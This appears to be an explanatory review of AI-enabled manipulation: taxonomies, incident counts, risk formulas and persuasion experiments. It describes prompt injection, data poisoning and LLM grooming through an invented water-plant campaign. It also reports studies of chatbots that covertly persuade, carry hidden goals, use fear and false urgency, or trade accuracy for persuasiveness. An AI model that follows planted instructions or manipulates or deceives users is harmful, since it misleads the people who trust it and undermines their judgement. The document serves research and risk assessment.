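# Adversarial manipulation through AI systems and the limits of risk models that try to predict it

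## What adversarial manipulation is, how it is classified, and what a risk model computes

Adversarial manipulation through AI systems is the use of AI to influence people or institutions against their own interests by bypassing their judgement. The adversary may be a government, a political campaign, a company or a fraudster. It pursues a goal and changes its methods when someone blocks them, unlike a storm or a faulty product. Election officials, regulators and AI companies want to know how much harm to expect from such adversaries. A risk model estimates this harm by combining estimates of how often attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

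An adversary can use AI as a tool. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The voters themselves used no AI. An adversary can also target an AI system. Researchers once planted misinformation in the stored memories of BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that kept notes on earlier conversations. In a case like that, the adversary corrupts a system that other people rely on, and the system repeats the falsehood to them in its usual tone, without the adversary ever contacting them. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists both cases in a collection of press reports.

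An adversary can corrupt an AI system without breaking into it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts alerts for a security team. An adversary plants instructions in a document, the assistant later retrieves the document and treats the instructions as a command, and a serious alert never reaches a human analyst. This is *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. In *data poisoning*, the adversary acts earlier, placing text in a model's training data to change the model's behaviour. In *LLM grooming*, which needs no instructions, the adversary publishes text in bulk and relies on language models learning or retrieving it. This is easiest in a *data void*, a question on which so little reliable text exists online that planted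 text dominates the answer.

An adversary can easily combine the two routes by using one language model to write articles in the hope that another will read them. Whichever route an effort uses, analysts call it an *influence operation* when it is organised and hides who is behind it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the harm each can do

"Influence" is the broadest term in this literature. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion applies pressure that the target cannot realistically refuse, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances, such as a poor command of the language. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way that the target could resist, at least in theory.

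Persuasion then splits according to its means. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. For manipulation, El-Sayed and colleagues set three conditions on an AI system's output:

1. It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, a preference or a behaviour.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
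3. It does so in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.

Rational persuasion also meets condition 1, so it differs from manipulation only in its means. None of the conditions requires the attempt to succeed. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, but manipulation does not require deception. For example, a caller can frighten a pensioner into a bad investment using only true statements.

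In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on these definitions and use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably for influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how those choices are presented (with a pre-ticked box, for example).

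Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to separate in a definition than in a conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Many philosophers think manipulation has to be covert, but others have offered counterexamples. The definitions were also written with a model and its user in mind, and do not quite anticipate AI as target. A chatbot that retrieves and cites a planted article appears to be offering evidence, and the transcript would contain no flattery, threats or false urgency. The adversary introduced the misrepresentation earlier, when writing the article, so a test that searches a model's answers for manipulative language would probably miss it.

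Both groups of researchers separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done by trying to bypass someone's judgement, and Akbulut and colleagues hold that every act of manipulation involves it. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for that person. As a proxy for process harm, Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, the frequency with which a model uses manipulative cues. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour compared with a baseline group. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

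The outcome harms that matter for a risk model are these:

- False beliefs about a person, a product, an event or a public danger.
- Changed votes or purchases. The fake Biden calls aimed at turnout, which an adversary can lower without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.
- Money lost. In one case that Marchal and colleagues record, a finance worker transferred $25 million to scammers who had used AI to impersonate several of the worker's colleagues on a video call.
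- Corrupted official decisions. Researchers have used the language model GPT-3 to send mass emails to US state legislators. A legislator who judges public feeling by the mailbag could take such letters for the views of constituents.
- Lower trust in true evidence. Once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend.

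The last of these can grow out of publicity about fakes in general, without a successful campaign or even a campaign against the person who ends up misled. Methods that add up harm attack by attack therefore have trouble accounting for it.

### Five taxonomies and one invented campaign

Several groups have tried to classify adversarial manipulation through AI systems, but they have classified different things. To see how, suppose an adversary wants the residents of a town to believe that their new water plant is making people ill. It uses a language model to write 300 articles and publishes them on twenty websites made to look like local news. A resident asks a chatbot with web search whether the water is safe. Few other sources discuss the plant, so the chatbot retrieves three of the planted articles and repeats the claim. Some weeks later, a regional newspaper prints a story about the illness.

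Marchal and colleagues sort reported misuse into tactics that exploit what generative AI can do and tactics that compromise the AI systems themselves. The first group includes several closely related tactics. Impersonation means imitating a real person who appears to speak or act in real time, appropriated likeness means placing a real person in a still image, and sockpuppeting means inventing a person. Falsification means fabricating documents, places or events.

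*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers only attacks on AI systems. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system. For generative AI, the possible goals are to disrupt the service, extract private information, unlock forbidden uses, or commit an "integrity violation". In an integrity violation, which is the goal that concerns manipulation, the attacker makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, and so uses people's trust in the system against them. Capabilities range from sending queries to altering the model's parameters. An attacker with "resource control" can change the web pages or documents that the model reads while it works, and one with "training data control"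 can insert or modify examples that the model learns from.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, classifies AI risks of all kinds. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. It classifies them by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system's release. It also classifies them by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and a risk may belong to more than one of these.

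DISARM, short for Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management, covers the steps of a campaign. It is modelled on a catalogue of hacking techniques that cybersecurity analysts use. Debunk.org, a group that investigates disinformation, explains in *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* that version 1.6.1 has four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), containing 16 tactics and 391 techniques. The tactics, listed in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics*, run from planning a strategy to assessing how well the operation worked. Every technique has a code, such as T0085.001 for "Develop AI-Generated Text", so different analysts can count the same behaviour across many cases.

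For reach, analysts mostly use the Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, started from the observation that investigators watching a live operation cannot measure changes of opinion, though they can see where its content travels. The scale has six categories:

| Category | Criterion | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the community where the operation started | A Polish network that posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and fell silent within a couple of hours |
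| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or presence on several platforms without such spread | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions almost only from its own accounts |
| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from an Iranian operation, that Reuters briefly reported |
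| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats the message | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had pushed 16 days earlier |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016, after which senior staff resigned |

An operation can move down the scale as well as up. Operations usually stay in Category Three only briefly, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts reporters.

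The water-plant campaign has a place in all five schemes:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Where the campaign falls |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Reported misuse, by tactic | Falsification, for the invented illnesses; scaling and amplification, for the 300 articles; counterfeit too, if a site copies a real newspaper's design |
| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks on AI systems | Generative AI; deployment stage; integrity violation; resource control; little knowledge of the model's workings |
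| AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues | Risks, by cause and subject | Human, intentional, after release; subdomains 4.1 (disinformation and influence at scale) and 2.2 (security vulnerabilities and attacks) |
| DISARM | Steps of a campaign | Prepare phase: AI-generated text (T0085.001), then the fake sites under "Establish Assets" and "Establish Legitimacy"; execute phase: "Deliver Content" and "Maximise Exposure" |
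| Breakout Scale, by Nimmo | Reach | Category Two until the newspaper prints the story, Category Four afterwards |

Some of these classifications are arguable. NIST connects resource control with indirect prompt injection, which normally suggests hidden instructions, but the planted articles contain none. If a developer later gathers the twenty websites into a training set, the same articles become data poisoning. From the chatbot company's side, the case might belong under the MIT subdomain for AI systems that inadvertently spread false information.

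The resident's conversation with the chatbot is the part of the campaign that fits the Breakout Scale worst. It happened in private and left no post for an investigator to trace, so even a thousand such conversations would not move the campaign up the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that Nimmo's scale suits operations that seek to go viral, but works poorly for those that build relationships with individuals, settle into a community or alter the information inside a model. The AI company Anthropic reached a similar view in April 2025, after it disrupted an operation that focused on building relationships.

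### Why categories and incident counts are not probabilities

A taxonomy shows what can happen. Estimating how likely it is requires knowing how often it happens and out of how many opportunities, and none of the five schemes records this. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood or severity. Their finding that 35% of the risks are intentional describes what the writers of 74 documents chose to discuss, so ten more documents about deepfakes would change the share without changing the danger. DISARM has a similar limit. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* explains that its compilers drew on both historical and hypothetical techniques, so a technique can have a code before anyone has used it.

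The Breakout Scale comes closer to measuring something, but its categories are ranks, so a Category Four operation is not twice as harmful as a Category Two. Nimmo describes what the scale assesses as potential impact, and his best example is a pair of rival rallies that Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised in Houston in May 2016. The invitation to one rally encouraged people to bring firearms, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Raw audience figures, such as the estimate that as many as 126 million Facebook users may have seen the agency's content, establish the size of an operation but are almost no evidence of its effect.

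Databases of AI incidents count real events, but their totals differ widely. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build largely from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor has lately averaged more than 300 a month. At that rate, the OECD's monitor collects about as many incidents in five or six weeks as the AI Incident Database does in a year. The two cannot both be measuring how often AI incidents occur, and probably neither does.

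Changes in the number of recorded incidents over time are also hard to interpret. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. In a roundup of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, Atherton (2026) notes that some came from working through older reporting, and that the editors' methods can produce sharp clusters, such as a batch of cases from Kosovo. A cluster of new entries therefore does not necessarily reflect a surge in incidents.

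Incident databases are most likely to miss the manipulation that succeeds. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five stages an incident must pass through before it enters a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. If half the incidents at each stage got through (an invented rate, to show the arithmetic), about 3% would reach the database. Manipulation tends to drop out at the first stage, because a person who believes a forged recording does not know there is anything to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reaches a similar conclusion about slow harms such as subtle persuasion, which rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

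The same bias affects the split between the two routes. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024, and nearly nine in ten used AI as a tool. They found only two real-world compromises of AI systems, and neither aimed to mislead the public. One protected artists' images against unauthorised use in training, and the other gave users an uncensored chatbot. Other attacks on AI systems may have gone unreported, since a quietly corrupted chatbot may not make the news the way a faked phone call from a president does. Marchal and colleagues themselves warn of this possibility.

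Even a complete count of incidents would not show how common they are, because fifty corrupted answers in ten thousand conversations is a far higher rate than fifty in ten billion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a remedy from epidemiology, which is to divide incidents by a measure of exposure, correct for the delay between an event and its report, and use search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. This is sensible, but applying it to covert campaigns would first require a usable measure of exposure. Failed attacks are also scarce in the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, that organisations seldom report controls that worked, and that none of its figures estimates how common anything is.

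The true number of incidents is unknown, but assuming a range for the unreported share puts bounds on it. If a share *u* of incidents goes unreported, the true number is the reported number divided by (1 − *u*). For the 362 incidents reported in 2025, if *u* is between 50% and 95%, the true number is between 724 and 7,240. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rates of harm and also finds that the bounds widen as the unreported share grows.

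### The risk formula

Most quantitative risk models, however elaborate, start from a product of three factors:

**expected yearly harm = number of campaigns × chance of success × harm per success**

To take an example with invented numbers, if there were 200 campaigns a year, each with a 2% chance of succeeding, and each success caused $1 million of harm, the expected harm would be 200 × 0.02 × $1 million = $4 million a year.

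Suppose the estimate of each of the three factors could be up to three times too high or too low, which would be good precision for this subject. If all three are three times too high, the true figure is $4 million divided by 27, or about $0.15 million. If all three are three times too low, it is $4 million times 27, or $108 million, which is 729 times the lower figure.

That is the worst case, and errors often cancel. If the three errors are independent, and each factor of three marks the same level of confidence on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3 to the power √3, or about 6.7, either way. This narrows the range to roughly $0.6 million to $27 million. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because an adversary that discovers a method with a high success rate has a strong incentive to run more campaigns, and the first two factors would then rise together.

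Expected harm is also an average over many possible years, and any single year can be far from it. The numbers above imply four successes a year. Suppose that 99 successes in 100 cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $90.1 million. The average is still $1 million per success, or $4 million a year. Yet most years would bring about $0.4 million of harm, and roughly one year in 25 would bring more than $90 million. A forecast of $4 million would look much too high in most years and much too low in the rest, even though the average was right. A few years of low harm are therefore weak evidence against such a model.

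The chance of success covers more separate steps than the other two factors. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, separates the steps a message goes through: someone creates it, a platform makes it visible, a person encounters and interprets it, and only then may a belief change. To use figures that are again invented, a 2% chance of success could come from a 50% chance that the campaign becomes visible outside its own accounts, a 40% chance that it then reaches its intended audience, a 50% chance that they believe it and a 20% chance that they act on it (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02). An estimate that stops at visibility would put the chance of success at 50%, which is 25 times too high if success means action. *Maps Without Destinations* (SKEMA Publika, 2026) counts only a change in behaviour as influence, measured against what would have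 happened without the campaign, and treats reach as at best an intermediate variable. By that strict standard, very few real operations have a measured success rate.

Propaganda and fraud are much older than language models, so not all the harm from campaigns that use AI can be attributed to it. *Uplift* is how much more an adversary can achieve with AI than without it, and estimating it in money means running the formula for both cases. If the adversaries in the example could manage only 120 campaigns without AI, with a success rate of 1.5%, the expected harm would be $1.8 million, and AI would account for $2.2 million of the $4 million.

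The formula omits some harms and measures others poorly. The 196 campaigns that fail each year add nothing to the total, even though each one that tried to manipulate people caused them process harm. False beliefs and lost trust have no market price, so an analyst must either invent one or record these harms separately.

Each factor relies on different evidence. The main source for the number of campaigns is threat reports, in which AI companies and platforms describe the operations they have caught. These reports give a minimum because they leave out undetected operations. For the chance of success, experiments on people measure how far a message or conversation shifts beliefs and behaviour, and tests of AI systems measure how often planted text changes a chatbot's answer. Each kind of study covers one or two links of the chain. Evidence on the harm per success comes from case reports on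 elections, public bodies and frauds. The figures for fraud are the firmest because victims can count the money they lost.

When measurements are unavailable, analysts use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists. The Delphi method, for example, does this in several anonymous rounds. These probabilities are trustworthy to the extent that they show *calibration*, meaning that events the experts give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. All of these sources describe adversaries as they have behaved so far, or as specialists imagine them. But an attacker who learns of a defence can change all three numbers, so *adversarial risk analysis* instead derives the first factor, the probability of an attack, from a model of the attacker's own decision.

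## Experiments on people: how much AI changes beliefs and behaviour

Of the parts that make up the chance of success, researchers have by far most often measured whether a persuasive AI system changes a person's opinion during a conversation. In most of these experiments, paid volunteers from a survey website rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk to either a persuasive chatbot or a chatbot about something neutral, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the conversation caused the change, but it is weaker evidence about influence operations, because their targets have not been paid to listen.

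### What one conversation does to an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

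Chatbots changed voters' opinions of candidates in experiments during three elections, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Opinions about presidential candidates ought to be harder to move than opinions about policies. The figures here are from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. In a sample of a little over 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, which would explain much of the difference between countries.

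Even the 3.9 points is about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that roughly 10% of participants in Canada and Poland and 4% in the US reported that they now intended to vote differently, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the experiment did not test covert influence.

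A risk model needs to compare chatbots with whatever the adversary would have used instead. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which also models the cost of persuading a voter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on 12,988 people in August 2025, and these did better than video. The share of people supporting college tuition for illegal immigrants was 20 percentage points higher than in a placebo group after a chatbot conversation, and 13.5 points higher after a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for chatbots and 5.9 for video, but a technical fault had blanked the video, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from their earlier work.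 A conversation also takes longer than a half-minute video, so longer exposure may explain part of the chatbots' advantage.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, testing AI systems against several groups of human persuaders in live text conversations about UK policies. Participants were not told whether a human or a machine was writing to them.

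| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance; same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues; eight hours of paid research; same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
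| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight further hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. An adversary has no reason to set such limits. Still, a lead of four to eight points per conversation is modest uplift, and the number of conversations one operator can run at once may well matter more. AI would then raise the first factor in the risk formula, the number of attempts, as much as the second.

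### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

The 2025 experiments only partly support the idea that persuasiveness depends mainly on a model's size, which would let forecasters predict the danger from growth in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more training compute makes a model 1.59 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different *post-training* (the later stages of training, which shape how a model responds), differed by 3.5 points.

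For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change minds, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model from the previous year. An adversary could run such a model privately, without any AI company seeing the conversations. Refusals are not much of an obstacle with commercial models either, since the chatbots in the two experiments by Chen and colleagues agreed to persuade in all but one conversation.

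Personalisation had little effect, although it features in many warnings about AI persuasion. Giving the model a participant's earlier answers and demographic details added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combination of model, training and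 prompt that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. Participants also could not detect the errors. In the later contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Lying in conversation therefore neither helps nor hurts an adversary much, so the accuracy of a campaign's claims is a poor guide to its chance of success.

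Researchers disagree about how far the benefit of instructing a model to supply facts generalises. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues used the same wording as Hackenburg's group and found no overall benefit. In their second, with 6,157 people, an information prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. In the 2026 contest, by contrast, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect across the 13 human and AI conditions. These last two findings are correlations. The randomised comparison of prompts is better evidence, and in it the prompt's effect depended on the model. A risk analyst therefore cannot assume that a technique that works on one model will work on another.

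### From opinions to actions

Most adversaries benefit from changing people's opinions only if those people then act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to consider eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to hear from the organisation. After a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes with an AI, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

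The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts on the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause, and the effects on signing among people who already did.

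These correlations don't rule out a moderate link. With eight strategies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the strategies differed little in the signatures they produced (from 16.2 to 23.7 points), which leaves little variation to explain. The ranking of the fact-based strategy is harder to attribute to these limits, and it means that most of the literature, which measures only attitudes, could mislead a forecaster who wants to predict action. For example, an adversary who wants existing sympathisers to protest may not need to change anyone's mind.

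The conversations also affected how much people donated. In the last part of the contest with human experts, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The choice was real, but the stake was so small that it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it to a pensioner's savings.

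### Does manipulative behaviour predict harm?

The experiments so far tested persuasion of any kind. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to test manipulation specifically, using Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. A second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. The comparison group read static cards that also favoured one side. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

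The results are given as odds ratios. In the public policy studies, some people initially opposed the side they were about to hear. Of those who talked to the model with only a hidden goal, 232 switched sides and 276 did not, so the odds of switching were 232/276, or 0.84. Of those who read the cards, 174 switched and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. The shares who switched were 46% and 31%, so people who talked to the model were about 1.45 times as likely to switch, not 1.83 times.

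An odds ratio also depends heavily on how well the comparison group did. Here are the shares of people whose existing view became much stronger:

| Domain | After the cards | After the model told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

The figures in the last column measure what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading material, so they cannot be used to rank the three domains by danger. They make manipulation look dangerous in finance and harmless in health, even though a larger share of people hardened their view after talking to the model about health than about finance. This is because the finance cards had very little effect on their own, while the health cards, written as reviews from other users, had a large one.

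Effects on behaviour were smaller. When given only a hidden goal, the model raised the share of people willing to sign a petition from 34% to 39% but had no clear effect on donations. In finance, 62% of the people who talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, neither version had a clear effect on behaviour.

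In the public policy part of the study, the researchers also used a language model to check every reply for eight manipulative cues. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. Despite this more than threefold difference, the instructed model was not detectably more successful. The odds ratios for switching sides were 2.10 and 1.83 respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the other three outcomes also showed no detectable difference.

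This makes it harder to predict harm from a model's behaviour. A risk model that used the cue rate to measure harm would have rated the first version more than three times as dangerous as the second, although the two were about equally effective. A filter that blocked replies containing cues would have let most of the second version's replies through. Individual cues were no better as predictors. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. Even here, the causation may be reversed, because a model could start appealing to fear when someone is already resisting.

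This finding is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate difference between the two versions. The automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of borderline ones, so the cue rates are approximate. In finance and health, the version with explicit instructions outperformed the other on some measures of belief. Nobody validated the judge in those domains, so cues may matter there. Counting manipulative cues is still a reasonable way to measure process harm, but it cannot replace measuring outcomes.

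Results did not generalise well between countries either. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US, while the UK and the US resembled each other more. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money, although fewer of them became surer of their view. Because these comparisons pooled the conditions, they show that people responded differently to the tasks but do not show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed. Either way, an estimate from British survey workers is a weak basis for forecasting an Indian election.

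### Why a simulated voter is a poor substitute

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics boards rightly restrict them. Some safety evaluations therefore use a second language model in place of a human voter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025, updated 2026) reports very high success rates in such tests, far above any in the experiments with people.

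A side study by Akbulut and colleagues shows a problem with using simulated participants. Each participant had a written persona, with instructions either to tend to accept the other model's advice (low resistance) or to challenge it (high resistance). Because the experimenter's instructions affect how easily a participant is persuaded, the success rate mostly measures the persona. Simulated voters also differ from real ones in that they read every word, don't get bored and have no friends to consult afterwards.

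The persuading model also behaved differently when simulated participants replaced real people. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of its replies under explicit instructions and 22.3% without them, both more than double the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. They were also free to prompt the model more aggressively when no human would read the output, which may account for some of the increase. Simulated users are a cheap way to test whether a model will attempt manipulation, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

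### Dismissing true evidence as fake

In all of these experiments, someone tries to create or strengthen a belief. The liar's dividend comes from weakening a true belief, and it doesn't require a chatbot. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw an invented response from the politician, who in some versions falsely called the story misinformation.

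When the evidence was a written report, that false claim raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. It was largely ineffective against video. The claim did not reduce general trust in the media, so the experiments give more support to the worry that a guilty politician escapes some blame than to the worry that people stop believing anything. The video result is the most likely to be out of date, because the experiments came before convincing AI-generated video was cheap and familiar. Voters who have since seen plenty of it may find the excuse easier to accept.

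### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence on voluntary exposure comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each participant's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

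The eight-week stealth campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

The main obstacle was getting universal basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Low exposure does not explain the whole gap between the stealth and open conversations, because a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. If the whole effect fell on the 60% who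 saw a mention, it would be 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

A persuader could push harder, but would risk being discovered. In May 2025, people noticed when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk people out of economic misconceptions. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

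Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. The stealth result is the closest available estimate of the effect when a company secretly slants its own product or an adversary corrupts someone else's. It is reassuring, but it covers only one policy, which the researchers chose partly because it was easy to bring up.

It also fits the data void poorly, where the user asks the question. A smaller test in the same study is closer to that case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or slanted in favour of social media. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times that of the stealth campaign, and it came from one conversation on a subject that people had deliberately opened.

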